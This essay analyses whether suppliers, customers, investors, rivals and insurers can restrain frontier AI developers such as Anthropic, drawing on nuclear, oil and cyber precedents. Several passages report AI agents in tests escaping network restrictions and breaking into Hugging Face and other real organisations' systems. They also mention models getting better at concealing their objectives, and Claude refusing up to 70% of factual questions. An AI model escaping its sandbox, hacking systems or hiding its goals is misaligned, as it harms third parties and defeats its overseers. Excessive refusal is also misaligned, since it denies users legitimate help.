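Amazon's shareholding gives it a reason to prevent certain disasters. If an accident brought lawsuits, drove away customers and halved Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose $37 billion. Amazon therefore has a large financial stake in preventing any harm that would cost Anthropic money, but very little in stopping a profitable release that endangers people who can't make Anthropic pay.

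The suppliers' shares do not give them much say either. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its "strategic business partners" hold mainly non-voting shares. They would have to withhold computing power instead, but most of the contracts appear to be firm. About $213.8 billion of the commitments, or 24%, carry conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

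Anthropic rents computers at the Colossus data centre complex from a rival, SpaceX, which also owns xAI. According to the investment firm InterCapital, either party can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX reportedly earns about $1.25 billion a month from the deal, which gives it a good reason to continue. If SpaceX did cut off access, nobody could be sure whether it was worried about Claude's safety or wanted more customers for xAI's Grok.

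Anthropic can partly protect itself by spreading its work across chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so that it could survive losing one supplier. This helps only while the others have spare capacity. In a shortage, suppliers have the advantage, as Galbraith's exception implies.

Google's position is the most complicated because it designs chips, rents out computing, owns part of Anthropic and sells a competing model. Ibison, in *AI and countervailing power in the UK*, reports on a 2024 workshop whose participants said that this sort of integration, in which one company controls a whole supply chain, weakens the market's power to check AI companies. Galbraith's theory depends on the buyer and seller wanting different things, and Google is on both sides.

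### Large customers

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its computing bills are fixed. This gives large customers a lot of power over the company, and what they would use it for depends on what worries them.

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot judge its risks, so a developer that can show its products are safe will sell more of them. They want standard disclosures that let buyers, investors, auditors and insurers compare developers and reward the careful ones. They expect markets would then do some of the enforcing, because a careless developer would lose money even if no official caught it.

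They express a buyer's or investor's view of a risky project as

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*).

*RAV* is the project's risk-adjusted value, *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) is how widely the return might vary, and *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes that variation.

In an invented example, a careful AI system has an expected return of 100 and a variation of 20, while a careless one has an expected return of 110 and a variation of 60. A cautious buyer with a *λ* of 0.5 values them at 90 and 80 and chooses the careful system. During a boom, when *λ* might fall to 0.1, the same buyer values them at 98 and 104 and chooses the careless one. Tomei and colleagues themselves say that people accept more risk in periods of hype.

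Suppose the careless system also does damage worth 50 to people outside the deal. Neither calculation changes, because *E*(*X*) is the buyer's own return and leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. Better disclosure would help buyers see the 60 without giving them a reason to care about the 50. Tomei and colleagues say they do not expect market forces alone to protect society.

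Some evidence supports their optimism. Fortune attributes Anthropic's popularity with large businesses partly to its focus on safety. But customers may mean something narrower by safety than safety researchers do, such as a model that does not leak their data or delete their files.

The third quarter of 2026 offers weak evidence that customers respond more to what they notice at work than to safety incidents. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter. He attributes this to models that users disliked, problems over data retention and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, all of which customers would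 notice at work. However, customers may have heard about the incident too late to react, and Anthropic had incidents of its own, so anyone leaving OpenAI on principle had no alternative with an obviously better record.

Customers can also make restraint expensive. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even customers who do not favour surveillance may do this because they want a supplier that is not fighting the government.

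Sometimes a customer's self-interest protects outsiders. Tomei and colleagues mention that AI companies have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales, promising to pay if someone sues the customer over what the AI did. If a model reproduces an author's text and the customer publishes it, the author can sue the customer, and the developer covers the cost. This gives the developer a reason to protect authors, even those who aren't its customers. The arrangement works because copyright law gives the author a claim against the customer, and it doesn't help people harmed by a model that escapes during testing.

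### Investors

To sell shares to the public, a company must describe itself in a prospectus, and American law lets investors sue if the document contains a serious falsehood or leaves out something important. Anthropic had talked about human extinction for years with little harm to itself, and the talk helped set it apart from competitors, as The State of AI observes. In October 2026 its directors and officers had to sign a statement of the risks, backed by some of the largest banks on Wall Street.

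About 94 of the resulting document's roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, by Nolan's count. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its own models do a growing share of its safety research and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". A regulator or litigant can now quote these admissions back to the company.

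But disclosing a risk mainly protects a company against shareholders who complain later, and doesn't commit it to reducing the risk. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought it played down the danger and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The business relationships are also hard to follow. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared an amended version with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found eighteen ties, only four of which both sides disclosed by name. For example, Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai without naming it in the prospectus.

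How investors use the information depends on how they expect to lose money. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving AI as a real investment risk that could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or damaged trust among customers. Most of these give investors a reason to want safe models. But a careful developer with doubts about a model would also choose to deploy it more slowly, and the analyst counts slower deployments as a loss. Similarly, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

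Anthropic's spending commitments, which total $895.4 billion, add to the pressure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. At that rate it would take about thirteen years to bring in enough to cover the commitments, even if it spent nothing on anything else. Some of the payments run until 2045, and Anthropic may be able to cancel about a quarter of the total, but it still has to grow very fast to afford the rest. Holding back a model for six months would delay income without delaying the bills. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) reports that the company had already returned to an operating loss in that third quarter.

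Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors in the developers are betting on speed and that their money "will not let the companies slow down". That conclusion is too strong for Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's estimate, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, enough to survive a long delay. Shareholders who want the founders to hurry cannot outvote them, but they can sell, which would lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money for the next data centre. The founders could accept that cost if they were willing to.

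### What rivals expose

A competing developer has the skill to find faults in a model and a commercial reason to publish them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, but judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. It also found that Claude models were easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini were.

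Each company published unflattering findings about the other and about itself. But the exercise was voluntary, each needed the other's help to remove the safeguards, and each tested models that were already on sale, too late to affect the decision to release them. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing its staff of breaking the terms of service, although it said that safety testing could continue. A company that feared retaliation could have gone easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment. Both would then have benefited from silence, much as Stigler's buyer and seller share a monopoly's profits.

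A disclosure by one developer can prompt a rival to check its own systems, without any formal arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI revealed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test run by an outside company and broken into the systems of real organisations. Rivals can also sue each other, as Musk sued OpenAI.

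### Why none slows down alone

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rivals agreed with much of what he said. None of them thought a company could slow down alone. Their situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, and some invented payoffs show why.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause. If both pause, each gets 8. If both continue, each gets 5, because the work is more dangerous. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. Each developer is better off continuing whatever its rival does, since it gets 10 instead of 8 if the rival pauses and 5 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both therefore continue and get 5, although each would get 8 if both paused.

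If customers or suppliers imposed a penalty of 3 on any developer that continued, breaking a joint pause would yield only 7, less than the 8 from keeping to it, so a joint pause would last. But neither developer would pause first, because pausing alone would still yield 0, while continuing alongside the other would yield 2. A developer would pause regardless of what its rival did only if the penalty exceeded 5. If only one developer faced the penalty, the other would still have its reason to continue, however large the penalty was.

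Unlike the developers in the example, real developers have more than two rivals, some of them in China, and a lead of a few months may be worth less than they believe. A company that does not want to slow down also has a reason to say that it cannot do so alone.

Anthropic's conduct nevertheless suggests that it believes this. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026 and replaced it with public goals that it grades itself on, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI.

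Rivalry had a better effect on outside evaluation, which a developer can allow without losing its place in the race. When Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. A developer that refuses when its rival has agreed looks as though it has something to hide. Nobody has measured whether rivalry restrains developers more than it speeds them up. On the evidence of 2026, developers copy each other's precautions when these take little time, but put competition first when caution would mean falling behind. This is consistent with the models in which each firm spends less on safety when it has more competitors.

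A market partner could change this most easily by setting the same terms for every developer at once. Nvidia is better placed than most to do this because it sells chips to nearly all of them, but it also earns more the faster they build.

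## Insurers

In return for a yearly premium, an insurer promises to pay for certain losses, including damages that its client owes to people it has harmed. This gives the insurer a financial stake in the safety of strangers, which customers and suppliers mostly lack. An insurer that covered every developer could set common safety terms, as Nvidia could, but it would also lose money whenever one of them had an accident, which Nvidia would not.

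An insurer first finds out how a prospective client works, and may send an engineer to inspect. If it dislikes what it finds, it can refuse cover, charge more or insist on changes first, such as sprinklers in a warehouse. It normally makes the client pay the first part of any loss, called the deductible, so that the client still suffers from its own mistakes. It can inspect again during the year, and after an accident it may refuse to pay if the client broke the terms. Some insurers also pay for research into safer equipment or lobby for stricter laws, as American car insurers did for airbags.

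Refusing cover is a powerful lever when a business cannot operate without it. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for most ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recounts. (CSIS is a Washington research institute. The study's sponsor, Fathom, promotes licensed private inspectors for AI, which the study recommends.)

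An insurer's interest in safety has limits, since nobody would buy fire insurance if there were no fires. It gains most from a safety improvement before the client's policy is renewed. Suppose it charges a client 5 and expects to pay claims of 4. If it persuades the client to fit an alarm that cuts expected claims to 3, its profit doubles from 1 to 2. But at the next renewal, a rival that paid nothing towards the alarm can offer to insure the safer client for 4. Insurers therefore tend to do more to prevent losses when they have few competitors. They also tend to do more for big clients, who are worth an engineer's time.

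### Judgment-proof firms and moral hazard

Suppose a company with assets of 30 runs a process that has a 10% chance each year of doing damage worth 100. A precaution that costs 2 would halve the chance. A company that could pay the full 100 would take the precaution, because it would cut expected damages from 10 to 5. But this company can lose only 30, so the precaution saves it 5% of 30, or 1.5, and it doesn't take it. Doubling the damages would not change its decision, because it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay them in full. An essay in Noema makes the same argument about AI developers, that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care how much bigger it gets.

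If the law makes the company insure itself for the full 100 and the insurer inspects, a fair premium is 10 without the precaution and 5 with it, so the company spends 2 to save 5. The law has to require the insurance because the lower premium and the precaution together cost the company 7 a year, and without insurance it would expect to lose only 3.

If the insurer cannot see whether the company has taken the precaution, it has to charge the same either way, so the company saves nothing by being careful. This weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss is called *moral hazard*, and it can leave the public worse off than if there were no insurance. For example, if the precaution cost 1 instead of 2, the company would take it when uninsured, to save 1.5, but would skip it when insured at a flat price.

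Insurance therefore reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions increase care by more than its promise to pay reduces it. Trout calls this a "net regulatory effect".

### Boilers, cars and oil wells

In April 1865 a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The next year, Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors examined boilers before the company insured them and regularly afterwards, and for much of its history it spent more on inspections than on claims. Boiler explosions later became rare, but steel also improved and states began to pass boiler laws, so nobody can say how much the company contributed. Its clients were also willing, since a boiler explosion would wreck their own factories.

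American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Its crash tests let buyers compare cars, which gives manufacturers a reason to build safer ones. The institute found that drivers of cars rated highest in one of its frontal tests were 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash than drivers of cars rated lowest. Insurers were well placed to fund this work because a safer design lowers claims whoever makes the car, whereas a manufacturer that invents one may soon see competitors copy it. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers contributed to the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads and medicine also contributed.

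Car insurance can also make drivers less careful. Trout cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia (2004) that found strong evidence of this moral hazard as more drivers bought cover. Closer supervision seems to help. Trout also cites a study by Jin and Vasserman, which found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30% safer when monitored.

Oil and gas wells in Texas give the clearest test of judgment-proofness. A small operator could pollute the groundwater, go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring operators to post a bond, which is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay up to a set amount if the operator does not. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that environmental outcomes improved substantially among small firms. An earlier version of the paper reported that about 6% of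 operators left the industry immediately, mostly small ones with worse environmental records than average. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut production by about 4%, while the largest 20% did not change theirs.

Some of the improvement therefore came from driving out bad operators, which is useful but different from making them careful. The bond also had little effect on large companies, which could already pay for their damage. A similar requirement might do little to restrain AI developers, which are also very large.

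A change in Michigan isolates the effect of pricing. The state had paid for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks out of a public fund, which charged careful and careless owners alike. When the state ended that arrangement, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. But insurers can see a fuel tank's age and construction quite easily, while an AI developer's safety practices are much harder to judge.

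### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data breaches, is the nearest precedent for AI insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on it to argue that insurance will do little for AI safety. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, cyber insurers competed on low prices and broad cover, required little of their clients and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed further attacks.

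Trout, who is more hopeful, acknowledges another bad practice. After a breach, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The client then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Insurers lose money when they pay claims, so they gain as much from defeating a valid claim as from preventing the injury behind it.

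Trout's defence of cyber insurers rests mainly on their pricing. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Yet by Trout's figures the industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums that year, below the 40% to 60% that insurers typically aim for. Losses rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and then fell back. But this shows only that insurers charged enough. They also excluded or capped cover for the worst attacks, which reduced their payouts but not the damage to their clients.

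Cyber insurers took more than twenty years to become more demanding. They now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed on a few basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login.

### Where insurance could help most

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) made the best-known case for insurers as private regulators. They pointed out that insurers set standards and monitor conduct as a government agency would, and weigh claims as a court would. Unlike officials, insurers lose money if they do this badly.

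Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, doubt that insurance often reduces harm. They argue that a deductible encourages care only because it leaves part of the loss uninsured, so it is odd to credit insurance for that care. They also stress that when one insurer spends money on prevention, its competitors can share the benefit. They accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and nearly all the best examples involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. The two sides disagree about how often insurance reduces harm, but neither claims that it always or never does.

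Trout takes the question case by case, asking first how far a firm's existing incentives fall short, and then whether its insurer has the means and motive to correct them. (He works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, but says it did not fund the research.) His answer depends on who suffers and how badly.

| | Victims are customers | Victims are outsiders |
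|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent accidents** | Little room for insurers to help: a firm whose model keeps giving bad advice loses sales | Little room: firms learn from frequent claims, and insurers put less effort into small ones |
| **Rare accidents costing over $100 million** | Some room: managers neglect rare disasters, but one that hits customers also hurts the firm | Most room: the market gives a firm little reason to prevent the disaster, and managers neglect it |

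Insurers have some advantages in dealing with rare disasters. A client's manager may leave before a disaster happens, but the company has to pay the premium every year. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200, so it has to consider very bad years. An insurer also has no stake in which of its clients wins a race for customers.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Trout cites one from China in which cover for frequent, minor pollution seems to have made firms more careless, and several on oil spills and leaking tanks in which insurance reduced the damage. But there are few such studies, and their findings may not apply to AI developers, which have little in common with petrol stations.

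### What insurers cover now

Most companies bought their liability policies before insurers had thought much about AI. These policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. The estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study led by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Silent cover is the worst case for safety because it covers accidents without anyone inspecting for the risks that cause them.

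Insurers are now withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026 an organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose its cover because of an accusation. Approval does not mean an insurer will use the exclusion, and AIG said it had no plans to. In July the drafting organisation confirmed it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

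That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and exposed another gap in cyber coverage. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that most cyber policies cover attacks by an unauthorised person or with malicious code that a person has deployed. An agent acting on its own during a test may not count as either.

Other insurers are selling policies made for AI. Munich Re pays if a system performs below an agreed standard. Armilla covers errors and regulatory violations up to $25 million per client. AIUC insures AI agents for up to $50 million if they pass its tests, which outsiders repeat every quarter. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that fears about a lack of cover will prove exaggerated, because a separate market will develop,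 as one did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about ordinary business risks.

The developers themselves need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, and is paying from its own funds. An insurer with $300 million at stake has some reason to ask questions, but it will not worry much about a disaster that costs $100 billion, because its loss stops at $300 million.

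### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so a reserve of $20 million is almost always enough. But if all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model and one fault can affect them all, the insurer may pay nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the hundredth. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs fifty times the reserve.

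*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this dependence on a few models as the clearest new limit on what private insurers can cover. The dependence also makes insurers more likely to exclude a risk than to study it. Insurers have few past losses to learn from, and those vary widely. CSIS's examples of the cost of false or infringing AI output range from C$812, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

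Trout thinks insurers can price rare disasters reasonably well once they know what to look for. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 per reactor per year, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had put it at one in 20,000. But insurers had not thought to charge for an attack like that of 11 September 2001. That attack cost them $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

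An insurer can attack an AI model cheaply to see how it fails, which it cannot do with a nuclear reactor. But the developer has to give the insurer access, and some of the most dangerous models are available only to selected users. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that underwriters could not properly evaluate frontier models.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds. They would put money in a trust and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster occurred. The bonds would raise more money for victims, but would probably restrain developers less than a single insurer with the same sum at stake, because scattered bondholders are unlikely to send inspectors.

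### When a developer insures itself

A large company can set up its own insurer, known as a captive. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but because the company owns it, it will not refuse to cover a product the company wants to sell, and so does not restrain the company. If the captive passes part of the risk to an outside insurer, that insurer has a reason to inspect the company, but only for the share of the risk it takes on.

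Developers can afford to do this because they are no longer judgment-proof for most accidents. In 2025 Trout asked whether each could survive a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. He thought Google, Microsoft and Meta easily could, smaller start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more money. Anthropic clearly could now, if Mowshowitz is right that it holds $131 billion. That is thirteen times the worldwide damage from NotPetya, which was about $10 billion, but less than 1% of the $16 trillion that Covid-19 is estimated to have cost the United States.

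So a developer that can pay the damages from a bad accident may still be unable to pay those from a catastrophe. Trout doubts that this is the main problem. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies each had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Both are in a race they consider historic, and a start-up that fears falling behind will worry more about that than about a lawsuit that may never come.

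### A mandate for catastrophes

Trout proposes that the law require the few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons, for $2 billion or more each. Insurers could not exclude these risks, and developers could not use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. He warns against instead making many companies buy about $100 million of general AI cover, because insurers would give each company little attention, exclude the disasters and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

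Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government could force insurers into a joint scheme, as it once did for nuclear power. Either body would have few clients and could lose a great deal on each, so it would have good reason to employ people who understand the technology. He prefers a mutual because its members would share the benefits of any safety research it paid for.

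Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one well enough to charge them differently. Trout concedes much of this but replies that a premium based only on a developer's size and sales would still slow the race by making rapid expansion more expensive.

The figures do not support that reply. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, and a premium of roughly one day's revenue will not slow a developer down. A $20 billion policy at the same rate would cost about eleven days' revenue, and it would reach the limit of what Trout thinks insurers can provide.

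Any restraint would have to come from the insurer's conditions, backed by the threat to refuse cover. If the law barred uninsured developers from operating, that threat would be enormous but hard to use. An insurer would hesitate to shut down a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars over a disputed test result. In a mutual, the company's rivals would help decide, and they might be too lenient, expecting the same treatment in return, or too eager to remove a competitor. Trout points out that no single member would control a mutual's board, and that American competition law would not let the mutual exclude developers arbitrarily. These safeguards address the risk of unfair exclusion better than the risk of leniency.

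The mandate also depends on developers being liable for the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) warn that insurance probably will not work without liability, because if a developer owes its victims nothing, its insurer has no claims to prevent. California's main law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires companies to disclose risks and safeguards but limits fines to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff note. Trout would make developers liable for certain catastrophes even without proof of negligence, which would also give insurers less reason to hide evidence.

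Even a well-designed mandate would cover only accidents. Insurers do not pay for harm that a client intends, because such coverage would give the client less reason to avoid causing it. If a criminal misuses a model, the victims may be able to sue the developer for careless safeguards, and an insurer could cover that claim. But if the developer itself sets out to do harm, its insurer can refuse to pay, and so has no financial reason to look for the wrongdoing.

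## Companies made liable for one another

An insurer has to learn how a frontier model works before it can judge the risk, but the developer's competitors already understand such models. They have little reason to use that knowledge to prevent an accident at another company, because the accident costs them little and may even bring them new customers. A law can give them a reason by making each company pay part of the damage that another causes.

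### What watching a rival is worth

In an invented industry of five companies, one has a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster. If the disaster happens, that company pays out everything it owns, damage worth 100 remains, and the law makes the other four pay 25 each. Those four can hire inspectors to examine the risky company, at a cost of 0.6 per inspector. The first inspector finds the obvious faults and lowers the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points, which saves each of the four 1 on average (4% of 25). Later inspectors find less.

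| Inspector | Fall in the chance of disaster | Worth to one company | Worth to all four | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 points | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 2 points | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Third | 1 point | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 0.5 points | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Acting together, the four companies would hire three inspectors, at a cost of 0.45 per company, and cut the chance of disaster to 3%. A company acting alone would pay for the first inspector but not the second, which leaves the chance at 6%. Even the first might not be hired, because each company would rather gain 1 from an inspector that another company pays for than gain 0.4 from its own. Economists call this free riding, and it gets worse as the industry grows. If twenty companies had to pay 5 each, the first inspector would save them 4 in total but only 0.2 each, so none would hire one.

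The example assumes that the inspectors can get faults fixed and that the other companies lose money from the disaster. If the culprit's collapse brought each of them new business worth 30, each would gain 5 after paying its 25 and would have no reason to hire inspectors.

### Nuclear operators

American nuclear operators are liable for one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires them to insure each site for $500 million against claims from the public. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its large reactors, wherever the accident happened. There are 95 such reactors, so these payments could add $15 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A company with twenty reactors could owe more than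 $3 billion for someone else's accident, although it would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. The charge is the same for every reactor, however safely its operator runs it.

No accident has ever cost enough to draw on the shared layer. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, out of $140 million of ordinary cover. But the accident frightened the other operators, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect one another's plants.

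The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Every two years, INPO sent a team of about twenty to inspect each site for two weeks. Some inspectors worked for other operators, but never for the one being inspected. INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president showed all the grades to the operators' chief executives in a private room. Anyone with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

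INPO also has some financial leverage over operators. Federal rules require $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for cleaning up the plant itself, and the only insurer that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the operators own. The mutual receives INPO's grades and charges well-rated sites less. It also requires its members to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. An operator that left INPO could lose the insurance it needs to stay open, and none had tried to leave by the time of the commission's report. This largely solves the free-riding problem, because every operator has to stay in and pay its share. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

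INPO's best-known success took years and needed the government's help. From late 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where they had found staff asleep on the job. They sent letters, came back and found much the same. INPO could embarrass the company, but it had no power to close the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, did have that power and finally ordered a shutdown. A panel of industry executives assembled by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several of the company's top managers lost their jobs.

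### What made the plants safer

American plants have had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. Taylor and Wolak cite a study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), which found that unplanned shutdowns became less likely after the accident and that the worst plants improved most. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. There have also been near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining.

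It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving none for comparison. The regulator also became stricter after 1979. Bigger, more experienced companies took over many of the plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running.

The best evidence for one of these rival explanations, the financial incentive to keep reactors running, comes from *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014). About half of America's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the open market. Hausman compared these reactors before and after the sales with reactors that had not changed hands, and found that safety improved at the ones that were sold. The estimates are noisy because fires and other unsafe events are rare (LSE summary, 2014). Still, both groups were under INPO and Price-Anderson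 throughout, so neither can easily explain the difference. The financial incentive probably can, since a reactor with a safety problem often has to stop, and a stopped reactor earns nothing. An AI developer that skips a safety test, by contrast, loses no revenue unless something goes wrong, and may start earning sooner.

People also disagree about why the operators founded INPO. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, thinks they realised that Price-Anderson had made them one another's insurers. But in 1979 the most an operator could owe for someone else's accident was $5 million per reactor, and the bill for Three Mile Island never grew large enough for the other operators to owe anything. They had much more reason to worry that the public might turn against all nuclear power. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives.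 Taylor and Wolak point out that the country could get its electricity elsewhere, so the threat of closing the whole industry was believable. They think banks face less of this pressure because people regard finance as essential.

INPO is good evidence that companies will inspect one another when an accident at one threatens them all, but much weaker evidence that shared liability alone would make them do so. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage every developer's reputation. That would give developers a similar reason to cooperate, although AI may be more like banking if too many businesses come to depend on it. Also, unlike AI developers, most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies. A utility in Michigan could not win customers in Pennsylvania when a plant there failed, so it had nothing to gain from the failure and little to lose by sharing what it knew.

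The nuclear arrangement is under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Another said it hoped to join, and others thought it too early to commit. Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from the shared liability, so a newcomer with a small design owes nothing for other companies' accidents. The regulator also plans fewer inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture.

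### Bankers and insurers

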